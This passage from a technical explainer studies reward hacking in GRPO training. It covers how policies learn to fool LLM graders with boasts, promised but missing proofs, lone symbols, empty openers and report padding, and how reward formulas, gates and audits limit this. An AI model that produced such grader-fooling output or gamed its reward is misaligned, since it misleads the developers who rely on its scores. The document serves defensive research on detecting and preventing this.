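Multiplying this by the number of responses in a training step gives the rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. The exposure figures below use this scale.

How often a policy is rewarded for a flawed response depends on how often it produces the response as well as how often the grader accepts it. One pattern from their experiments is a boast: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." Another announces that the answer is correct and promises a proof but doesn't give one. Suppose the policy generates 256 responses per step and boasts in 2% of them. If the grader accepts 60% of the boasts, the policy is rewarded for boasting 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 times per step. If the policy promises a proof in 0.5% of its responses and the grader accepts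 90% of those, it is rewarded for the promise 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times per step. A test of the grader alone would rank the promised proof as the worse flaw, even though the policy is rewarded more than two and a half times as often for boasting.

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues needed policies that differed in which patterns they tended to produce. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they used, produced the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each level. Thirteen of the patterns came from Huang and colleagues, and one, the "Thought process:" type of opener, came from Zhao and colleagues.

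Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven graders, including three control runs with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and the grader's verdict was the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of the policy's test outputs that were wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

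The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, that pattern was top in neither of the two simpler rankings. Lyu and colleagues then ran six more tests, each with just two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that ranking by exposure gave a different order from one of the simpler rankings, and they recorded their predictions before training.

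| Ranking used to predict the first exploit | Correct in 12 main runs | Correct in 6 two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 4 |

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all, which is an easier question. Across the 24 runs with the four main graders, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate alone. The experiment also varied the planted shares by a factor of 13, so the policy's habits could have a large effect on the results. Still, 18 correct predictions out of 18 is unlikely to be luck, even though the 12 main runs share only three starting policies.

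Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. A pattern earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off, and the step at which it took off was about 280 divided by its exposure. By this estimate, the boast in the example should take off at around step 90, but in two runs with almost the same rates as the example, it took off at steps 50 and 60. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps of the main runs.

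### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on two pools of problems. The starting model succeeded on about 17% of attempts in the hard pool and 76% in the easy pool. With the four main graders, they compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the pool. The policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems in 7 of the pairs and on the easy problems in none, even where exposure reached 9.4. The graders were equally strict on both pools, accepting 14.7% of flawed answers in each.

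The difference lies in how GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose the grader accepts a share q of the eight responses to a prompt and gives each of these a reward of 1. The group mean is q and the standard deviation, with a divisor of seven, is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so every accepted response gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

If the grader accepts only an exploit, q is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If the grader also accepts five honest answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. The same undeserved reward moves the policy more than four times as far when every honest attempt has failed.

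On easy prompts, an exploit can even be worse than an ordinary answer. The average advantage of a pattern is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

which is negative if the grader accepts the pattern less often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted around 21% of responses on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. A boast that they accept 60% of the time would average +0.96 on the hard prompts and −0.08 on the easy ones, so training on the easy prompts would slowly remove it. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average by how often the policy produced the pattern, the resulting score predicted which patterns the policy would exploit slightly better than exposure did.

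The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But the arithmetic applies to any GRPO run with a pass/fail reward, which is a reason to test a grader on the tasks that the policy usually fails. In the data-analysis example, those would be datasets on which hardly any of the agent's honest reports pass.

### Why the more accurate grader did worse

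Lyu and colleagues also trained their own policies against the two graders from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned grader correctly judged 97.9% of ordinary answers from the policy, half of them right and half wrong, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But on the hard problems, policies from all three starting points exploited the fine-tuned grader, while policies from only one exploited the base model.

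The fine-tuned grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%, respectively. Both graders were paired with the same starting policies, so the difference in exposure came entirely from these rates. With the base model as grader, exposure exceeded 1.92 from only one starting policy, and exploitation occurred only from that one. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the policy's ordinary answers contained almost no lone symbols or empty openers, which became common only during training.

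Fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference between the fine-tuned grader and the base model, because their prompts also differed. Only the fine-tuned grader's prompt included the question, which Zhao and colleagues had found raises false positives. Prompts can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 66.8% in the table above. They used different flawed answers, but their prompt also left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsense.

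The kind of error matters more than the overall error rate, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error, such as a grader that always passes "{", but not a random one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy with unit tests and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. The policy's best test score was 0.892 when 5% of wrong answers passed and 5% of right ones failed, and 0.893 when 30% of wrong answers passed and 15% of right ones failed. The score dropped substantially only when both rates approached one half, which makes the reward nearly random. Most settings had a single run, though, and random errors are not always this harmless. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the true score fall when their checker misread 15% of features.

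xVerify, a type of grader that gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning in text first, did resist these patterns. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against its 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation of a smaller version. But xVerify only compares an answer with a reference, so it can't grade a report. Newer general models vary widely. Of two that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5%.

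### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In both runs that tested the boast against the promised proof, boasting rose sharply first. In one of them, the promised proof rose sharply 20 steps later and had replaced the boast by the end.

A pattern becomes more common when the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. At the start, the grader accepts about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns are well above average, and the boast spreads faster because it is already more common. Once boasts fill most groups, the average acceptance rate rises to about 60%, and of the two patterns, only the promised proof, at 90%, is still above average. It can then take over if the policy still produces it occasionally. In the run without a takeover, the policy had stopped producing it.

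Fixing one flaw in the grader therefore may not delay reward hacking for long. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one chosen pattern. When they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy exploited the same pattern as before, because it had never depended on the blocked one. When they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, use of another surged only 10 or 20 steps later than use of the original had. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had almost no advantage, because the grader accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary responses.

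### How far the results carry

These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns because no policy at this scale would otherwise have exploited anything in the time available. A larger policy may find flaws outside the 14 patterns. The grader's verdict was also the whole reward. With a mixed reward, exposure should still matter, but the computed metrics also affect the advantages, so the threshold of 1.92 probably won't carry over.

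Unlike a lone "{", padding can appear in a report alongside good work. In experiments closer to this case, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bonus for one surface feature in a rubric grader. Exploitation began at step 68 when the odds of having the feature were about equal for good and bad answers, and at step 478 when the odds for good answers were about half those for bad ones. In two other settings the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. There are only six exploited cases, but it is plausible that a feature that often accompanies good work gets reinforced along with it. A developer should therefore also look for padding in reports that score well for good reasons.

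The training recipe also affects when exploitation begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with two loopholes. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. Sampling more responses per prompt and ordering the prompts from easy to hard each made policies reach that rate sooner. These results don't contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the recipe fixed, but they mean that a prediction of when exploitation will begin holds for only one recipe. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the typical onset for unseen recipes on a larger model with an error of about 11%.

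Measuring how often a policy produces a rare flaw is hard. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the rates of rare coding exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards cheating, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000, because most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating, which the method missed. The model learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. For now, plain sampling is safer, though it can miss very rare flaws. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 in a step of 256 responses. That is negligible over 300 steps, but if the timing rule held that far out, such a pattern could still take off at around step 1,550.

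### An audit before training

The following procedure combines these methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the grader's complete set-up, including the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and any code that extracts the answer. Test this set-up and then train with it unchanged, because a different prompt can turn a safe grader into an unsafe one.

2. Compare the grader with experts on ordinary work, and record how often it accepts bad work and rejects good work. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, recommend this check. In their tests at RAND, a policy research organisation, a single prompt containing the whole rubric matched experts better than more elaborate methods, including one that split the rubric into separate criteria. They didn't test which method resists exploitation.

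3. Collect flawed work. Start with the published strings and then add flaws that suit the task. For the data-analysis report, these could be a vague paragraph on missing values, limitations that fit any dataset, and a claim that the agent ran a check it never ran. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer software that rewrites good answers, or whole records of an agent's actions, so that they break the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 such violations in agent records, and three other graders missed 2 each. People should read the rewritten records before using them, since 14 of those 16 needed corrections by hand.

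4. Make changes that should not affect the score. Paraphrase the work, lengthen it, shorten it, change its layout, and submit the same text several times. None of the four graders that Dev, Sloan and colleagues tested was reliable on every test and task, although with 10 to 16 items per test their figures are rough.

5. Run the flawed work past both the grader and a stricter reference grader, and read the cases that only the training grader accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends this method for the computed part of a reward too. One of Ray's deliberately faulty answer checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 23%, and stricter number matching cut it to zero on the same cases.

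6. Calculate a false-positive rate for each exact wording, because wordings of the same type can differ by tens of percentage points. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems per string, which fixes a rate near 60% to within about four points.

7. Sample the starting policy on the prompts it will train on, and count how often each flaw appears. Keep hard prompts separate from easy ones. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses per pool, but a longer run needs more.

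8. Multiply the two rates and rank the flaws by exposure. Then compare each flaw's false-positive rate with how often the grader accepts the policy's ordinary work on the same prompts. A flaw well above that level is a danger even if it is rare, since it could take over later.

9. Fix the flaws at the top, retest with wordings that played no part in the fix, and rank the flaws again. Check that the grader still accepts good work in all the usual formats. One checker in Ray's tests accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

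10. Write down which flaw should appear first and roughly when. Repeat steps 7 and 8 on saved copies of the policy during training, and also whenever the prompts, the number of responses per prompt or the learning rate changes.

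## Combining computed and judged scores in training

Even a carefully tested grader accepts some bad work. How much the policy gains from those mistakes depends on the formula that combines the grader's score with the computed metrics, and on how the training method turns the combined reward into an update. The usual formula is a weighted sum, but under GRPO the weights often don't match how much each score influences the update.

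### The component with the larger spread dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved how closely each component of a summed reward tracks the advantage. For component i,

correlation with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) ÷ (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is just σᵢ/σ. The weights matter only because they stretch or shrink each σᵢ.

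Suppose half of the responses to a coding task pass the tests, and the tests have a weight of 0.8. The pass/fail score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which becomes 0.4 after weighting. If the weighted grader score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is uncorrelated with the test results, the total reward has a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.41. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.97 with the test results and 0.24 with the grader's score, so the tests have more influence, as the developer probably intended.

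In the data-analysis example, the opposite happens. Accuracy has a weight of 0.7 but hardly varies among the four reports in the group, so its weighted standard deviation is 0.025, compared with 0.039 for the grader's score. The two are uncorrelated in this group. Accuracy therefore has a correlation of 0.54 with the advantage, while the grader's score has a correlation of 0.84. The developer would need weights of about 0.79 for accuracy and 0.21 for the grader's score to give them equal influence on this group.

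Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a reward that combined BLEURT, which measures translation accuracy, with jReadability, which measures how easy the text is to read. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it returned a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the reward, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

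The same thing happened with Chinese, where the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. A large penalty for such outputs cut the share to 1.2% and raised the win rate against the untrained model from 33.2% to 71.5%. So the spread determined which reward the policy pursued, but much of the damage came from a flaw in the readability score that a simple language check could fix.

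### When a small weight protects nothing

Giving a distrusted grader a small weight, as a developer naturally would, may make no difference on the hardest prompts. The argument below is derived from GRPO's formula, not from experiments.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task and all of them fail the tests, so the analytic component is zero for every response. The grader gives one response a 1 and the others a 0, and its weight is w. One response then has a reward of w and seven have a reward of 0. The group mean is w/8 and the standard deviation, with a divisor of seven, is w/√8, so the first response gets

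advantage = (w − w/8) ÷ (w/√8) = 7/√8 ≈ 2.47

The weight cancels out, and the advantage is 2.47 whether w is 0.05 or 0.5. The size of the gap between the grader's scores cancels too, so a score of 0.52 for one response and 0.50 for the rest also produces 2.47. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this noticeably reduces the advantage only if the rewards differ by a similarly tiny amount.

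If only one of eight responses passes the tests and the grader gives all eight the same score, the correct response gets the same advantage, 2.47. Fooling the grader on an impossible task therefore changes the policy as much as solving a hard one.

The table shows the advantage of the response that fooled the grader when the tests have a weight of 1 − w. In the second and fourth rows, one other response passes the tests and gets a score of zero from the grader.

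| | w = 0.05 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight fail | +2.47 | +2.47 |
| One other response passes | −0.22 | +1.62 |
| All eight fail, no division by the standard deviation | +0.04 | +0.44 |
| One other response passes, no division | −0.08 | +0.38 |

A small weight on the judged score works unless every attempt fails, which is also when Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploit graders most readily.

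Groups in which every attempt fails are common. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and on 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

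In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) independently reach the same conclusion about small weights. They rewarded models for correct mathematics answers and added a bonus for any negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With Qwen3-1.7B, they tried bonus weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and a correctness score of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse with this bonus at a weight of 0.1, but it did with a bonus of the same weight for answers under 200 tokens. Its responses shrank to nine tokens, and it solved 21.3% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% without the bonus. Code computed both bonuses, which are easier to earn than most graders' approval, so an LLM grader's score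 may take longer to do this much damage.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so a tenth of the weight gives a tenth of the advantage, as the table shows. But Ichihara and colleagues proved that the component with the larger spread still dominates without the division, and in their Chinese experiment the model trained this way wrote 70.7% of its outputs in another language. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Without the division, an average of 0% of its outputs followed the format over five runs, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO.

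### Normalising each component separately

Another approach is to normalise each component within the group first and add the results afterwards:

advantage = (A − mean of A) ÷ (standard deviation of A) + (J − mean of J) ÷ (standard deviation of J)

MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately, within the group of responses to the same prompt, before adding the rewards together. GDPO, from Nvidia, does the same and then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

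Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of normalising each reward separately with two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the other response earns both rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a lead of one and a lead of two. With separate normalisation, the response that earns both rewards gets +1.41.

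In their tool-calling experiment, separate normalisation raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8% and its format compliance from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult US competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with separate normalisation and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Separate normalisation therefore roughly preserved accuracy while cutting overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. Code computed all the rewards in both experiments. In the Japanese translation task, separate normalisation kept Llama writing Japanese and raised its win rate from 35.6% to 68.8%.

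For the four data-analysis reports, the method would produce these advantages:

| Response | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| Better analysis, plain report | +0.27 | +0.84 |
| Same analysis, padded report | +1.46 | +1.73 |
| Weaker analysis, plain report | −1.25 | −1.99 |

The padded report still comes first, but its advantage is now 2.1 times that of the better analysis instead of 5.4 times.

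Separate normalisation helps here because the grader's scores varied more than the accuracy did. When they vary less, it does harm by increasing the grader's influence. In the coding example with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, it would raise the grader's correlation with the advantage from 0.24 to 0.71. If a grader's scores hardly differ within a group, the responses may be equally good, and the small differences may be noise or a reaction to a surface feature. Scale AI's production grader scored identical copies differently, and separate normalisation would give that noise as much influence as the tests.

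Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when reward models differ in reliability, and suggest weighting the components after normalising them. Liu and colleagues also apply their weights after normalising. The formula implies that such a weight doesn't cancel when every attempt fails. With a weight of 0.05, the response that fooled the grader gets an advantage of 0.05 × 2.47 ≈ 0.12, and rescaling the whole batch changes every prompt's advantages by the same factor. However, a tiny difference in the grader's scores still counts as much as a large one. A developer can avoid that by measuring each component's spread once, on earlier data, and always dividing by that figure. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed scales and saw no reward hacking and only slightly worse results, but warn that the scales can become unsuitable when the data change.

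If two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also mean that training changes little. In an instruction-following task, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. Llama's scores went from 5.26 and 0.42 to 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but a developer would have paid for a training run and received nearly the same model.

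The more serious limitation is that equal influence doesn't stop an easy reward from winning. With the brevity bonus, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B solved 15.1% of problems in four attempts under MO-GRPO, compared with 48.1% when they rewarded correctness alone. A simplified model shows why. The policy can take a shortcut that always earns the bonus, or do honest work that sometimes fails. Let η be the chance that a response earns both rewards at once, whichever route the policy takes, and ρ the chance that honest work otherwise succeeds. Under a plain sum, the shortcut's expected reward is higher by

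(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the difference is 0.09. Although honest work succeeds at least 90% of the time, it still loses to a shortcut that never fails. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then leads to the shortcut from any starting point. In their simulation, it did so even though the policy initially did honest work 45% of the time and took the shortcut only 5% of the time. MO-GRPO also led to the shortcut.

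### Paying the judged component only after a pass

A gate removes the shortcut's reward. Liu and colleagues define a conditioned reward as

rₖ counts in full if rₗ ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

In a mixed reward, rₖ would be the judged component, rₗ the analytic one and t the pass mark.

They compared this with changing the weights, using rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. When they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME barely moved. Only at 0.25 did it clearly rise. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a much larger effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B:

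| Training method | AIME accuracy | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last of these methods beat the untrained model on accuracy. Conditioning helped less with ordinary GRPO, where accuracy rose on AIME but fell by about a point on three of the other four test sets. Conditioning also made the reward weights effective again, so lowering the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily relaxed the length limit.

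The gate in Li and colleagues' experiments has the form

R = P × (1 + λJ) ÷ (1 + λ)

where P is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, J is the second reward and λ sets how much it adds. With λ = 1, a wrong response gets 0 whatever J is, a correct one gets 0.5, and a correct one that also earns the second reward gets 1. If all eight attempts fail, all the rewards are 0 and nobody gains from fooling the grader.

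Trained with the brevity bonus under this gate, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in four attempts, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. Trained on an equal sum of the two rewards, it solved 22.0%. In a programming task with a bonus for programs that finish within three milliseconds, which no correct program could do, Qwen3-1.7B solved 33.5% of problems with the gate and none with the sum.

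Taking the minimum of the two rewards, like a gate, gives no reward for a wrong answer. It failed on the brevity task, where the smaller model solved 14.2% and the larger 21.9%. This is probably because the minimum also gives no reward for a correct but long answer, so the policy could earn a reward only with a short guess that happened to be right. A gate should therefore give a reward for passing and add the judged score to it.

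It's usually obvious which component should be the gate. Where it isn't, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards behaviour it almost never showed before. In their tests, training on the bonus moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness. They note that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward measures the right thing.

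### Ranking the passing answers with an LLM grader

Code computed the second reward in all these tests of gates, but Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM grader with a rubric in *PAPO*. The grader scored the reasoning in mathematics solutions as fatally flawed (0), largely correct (0.5) or fully correct (1), while code checked the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

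When the grader's score was the whole reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The responses then kept getting longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the grader's score reached its maximum. Multiplying the grader's score by correctness prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, only slightly above the 46.3% reached with correctness alone as the reward.

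Tan and colleagues got more out of it by adding two advantages:

advantage = advantage for correctness among all responses + advantage for reasoning among the correct responses

A wrong response gets 0 for the second term. Accuracy reached 51.3%, and a stronger grader with a finer scale raised it to 54.7%. Normalising the reasoning score over all responses, with wrong ones counted as 0, gave 49.6% accuracy.

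Multiplying the correctness and reasoning scores can give a smaller gap in advantage between sound and flawed reasoning than using two separate advantages, because wrong answers add much of the spread in the group. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong, two are right with a reasoning score of 0.5, and two are right with a score of 1. The gap is 1.13 with multiplication and 1.73 with two separate advantages. The second advantage also distinguishes between responses when every answer is right, which correctness alone cannot do. By late in training on correctness alone, 69% of responses had an advantage of zero, compared with about 44% under the new method.

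When Tan and colleagues replaced the grader's scores with random ones, the policy did worse than one trained on correctness alone. The gain therefore came from what the grader measured, not just from more varied rewards.

### Learning from prompts where every attempt fails

A strict gate gives the policy no learning signal when every attempt fails. Two methods provide one by using a model's scores to rank the failed attempts, but both create some risk that the policy will exploit those scores.

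Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule-based answer check with a reward model for mathematics. Their method, HERO, rescales the reward model's scores separately for the responses that the rule marks wrong and those that it marks right:

marked wrong: −α + 2α × s
marked right: (1 − β) + 2β × s

Here s ranges from 0 for the lowest-scoring response with a given verdict to 1 for the highest. With α and β at 0.05, responses marked wrong get between −0.05 and 0.05 and those marked right get between 0.95 and 1.05, so a high score from the reward model can't lift a wrong response above a right one.

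Tao and colleagues compared HERO with weighted sums that gave the rule 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. On four test sets with easily checked answers, HERO averaged 62.0%, compared with 55.9% to 58.7% for the sums and 58.3% for the rule alone. On problems whose answers are hard to check, HERO scored 73.2%, compared with 60.2% to 61.4% for the sums and 61.0% for the rule alone.

When every attempt fails, all the responses are in the lower band and the reward model alone ranks them. The rescaling gives the best one +0.05 and the worst −0.05, even if their original scores were almost identical. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, it enlarges these differences, so the narrow band gives no more protection than a small weight does. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The division would cancel this factor,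 yet adding it raised the two scores from 60.8% to 62.0% and from 69.4% to 73.2%. This suggests that the division came earlier or was absent, unless the improvement was chance.

Ranking the failures contributed more to HERO's results than ranking the passes, which makes sense when the check rejects many correct answers. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker recognised only 68.4% of the correct responses, so some of the supposed failures deserved a higher rank. A thorough test suite would reject fewer correct answers, but the considerable risk of exploitation would remain. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

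VeriGate restricts the model's scores to these prompts. If at least one attempt passes and another fails, it uses ordinary GRPO on correctness. If all of them fail, a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, supplies the signal. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, normalised over the group. Agrawal and colleagues tested the gate by removing it, and by adding it to a simpler method that multiplies the step scores into one reward:

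| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate without its gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

They also tried constant mixing, which gives every step on every prompt its own score plus λ times the correctness of the final answer. Raising λ from 0 to 1 did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, particularly on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and AMC (a small set of competition problems). The gate seems to matter more than the exact form of the step scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over training on correctness alone were at most about four points.

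Agrawal and colleagues looked for exploitation by training only on hard prompts and scoring the responses with a second process reward model. When they trained on the product of step scores, responses averaged 0.508 from the reward model used in training and 0.033 from the second one. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.201 and 0.142, which suggests much less exploitation. But only 1.6% of VeriGate's answers on these prompts were correct, compared with 1.7% for the product method. Summing the later scores may also encourage long answers, since every extra step with a positive score adds to the credit of the steps before it.

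Ordinary prompts probably help to limit reward hacking in VeriGate, because correctness alone decides the updates on them, but they may not prevent it. In Li and colleagues' runs with small weights, correctness also dominated whenever some attempts passed, and the policy still collapsed. However, those runs gave a bonus for any negative number, which is much easier to earn than a high score for a chain of reasoning.

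### Constraints and saturating transforms

Before GRPO became common, researchers tried to limit how much a policy could gain from any one reward. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained training, in which each reward has a target and the policy gains nothing more from that reward after reaching it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find these targets. The developer first trains a policy on the reward with no limit and plots the reward against the score from a more trustworthy "gold" model. The target is the reward at which the gold score stops rising.

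A Lagrange multiplier then steers the policy towards the target. This weight rises during training while the reward is too low and falls once the reward is high enough. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The 2025 paper replaced this with a simple cut-off because the multipliers had adjusted too slowly, staying high after the policy had met its targets.

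For the data-analysis agent, a developer might find that scores from a reference grader stop improving once J passes 0.6. With a constraint at 0.6, padding that raises J to 0.8 would earn no extra reward. To find this threshold, the developer needs a reference grader and a throwaway training run, and may have to repeat the process after changing the grader's prompt.

Later work has refined the constraints. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives some objectives fixed weights and treats the others as constraints with multipliers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the changing multiplier because, according to the paper, multipliers guarantee safe behaviour only on average. It instead applies a fixed penalty, proportional to max(cost, 0), which acts only when the expected cost exceeds its limit.

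Constraints are still not safe under GRPO, because a multiplier is a weight, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it when every attempt fails. When Li and colleagues adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' method for the brevity task, the two Qwen3 models solved 14.0% and 22.2% of problems, about the same as with an equally weighted sum.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward so that large values bring little further gain, then adds the results. The transform is

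log(1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʳ))

where r is how far the reward lies above a reference value. A response with rewards of 2 and 2 and one with rewards of 4 and 0 have the same plain sum. After the transform, the balanced response gets −0.25 and the lopsided one −0.71. Increasing the 4 to 8 would add less than 0.02, so the policy has to improve the weak component instead. The sum therefore behaves like a logical AND. In experiments with two rewards it beat the untransformed version, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of many responses.

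GRPO can also undo the effect of a saturating transform, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If the other reward component is the same for every response in a group, this division turns a transformed difference of 0.02 into a full-sized advantage. Saturating transforms are more promising for selection, or for training methods in which a small difference in reward leads to a small update.

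### What a gate leaves open

A gate does not prevent exploitation among the responses that pass it. In the data-analysis example, the developer could require an accuracy of 0.68, perhaps because a simple baseline model achieves that. The weaker analysis, at 0.65, would then lose its judged score, and padding could not restore it. But the padded report has an accuracy of 0.70, so it passes, and its advantage is still 2.1 times that of the better analysis.

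Tan and colleagues replaced their grader's score with a reward for length. When they applied this reward to all answers, accuracy fell to 1.7%. Restricting it to correct answers slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, as accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%.

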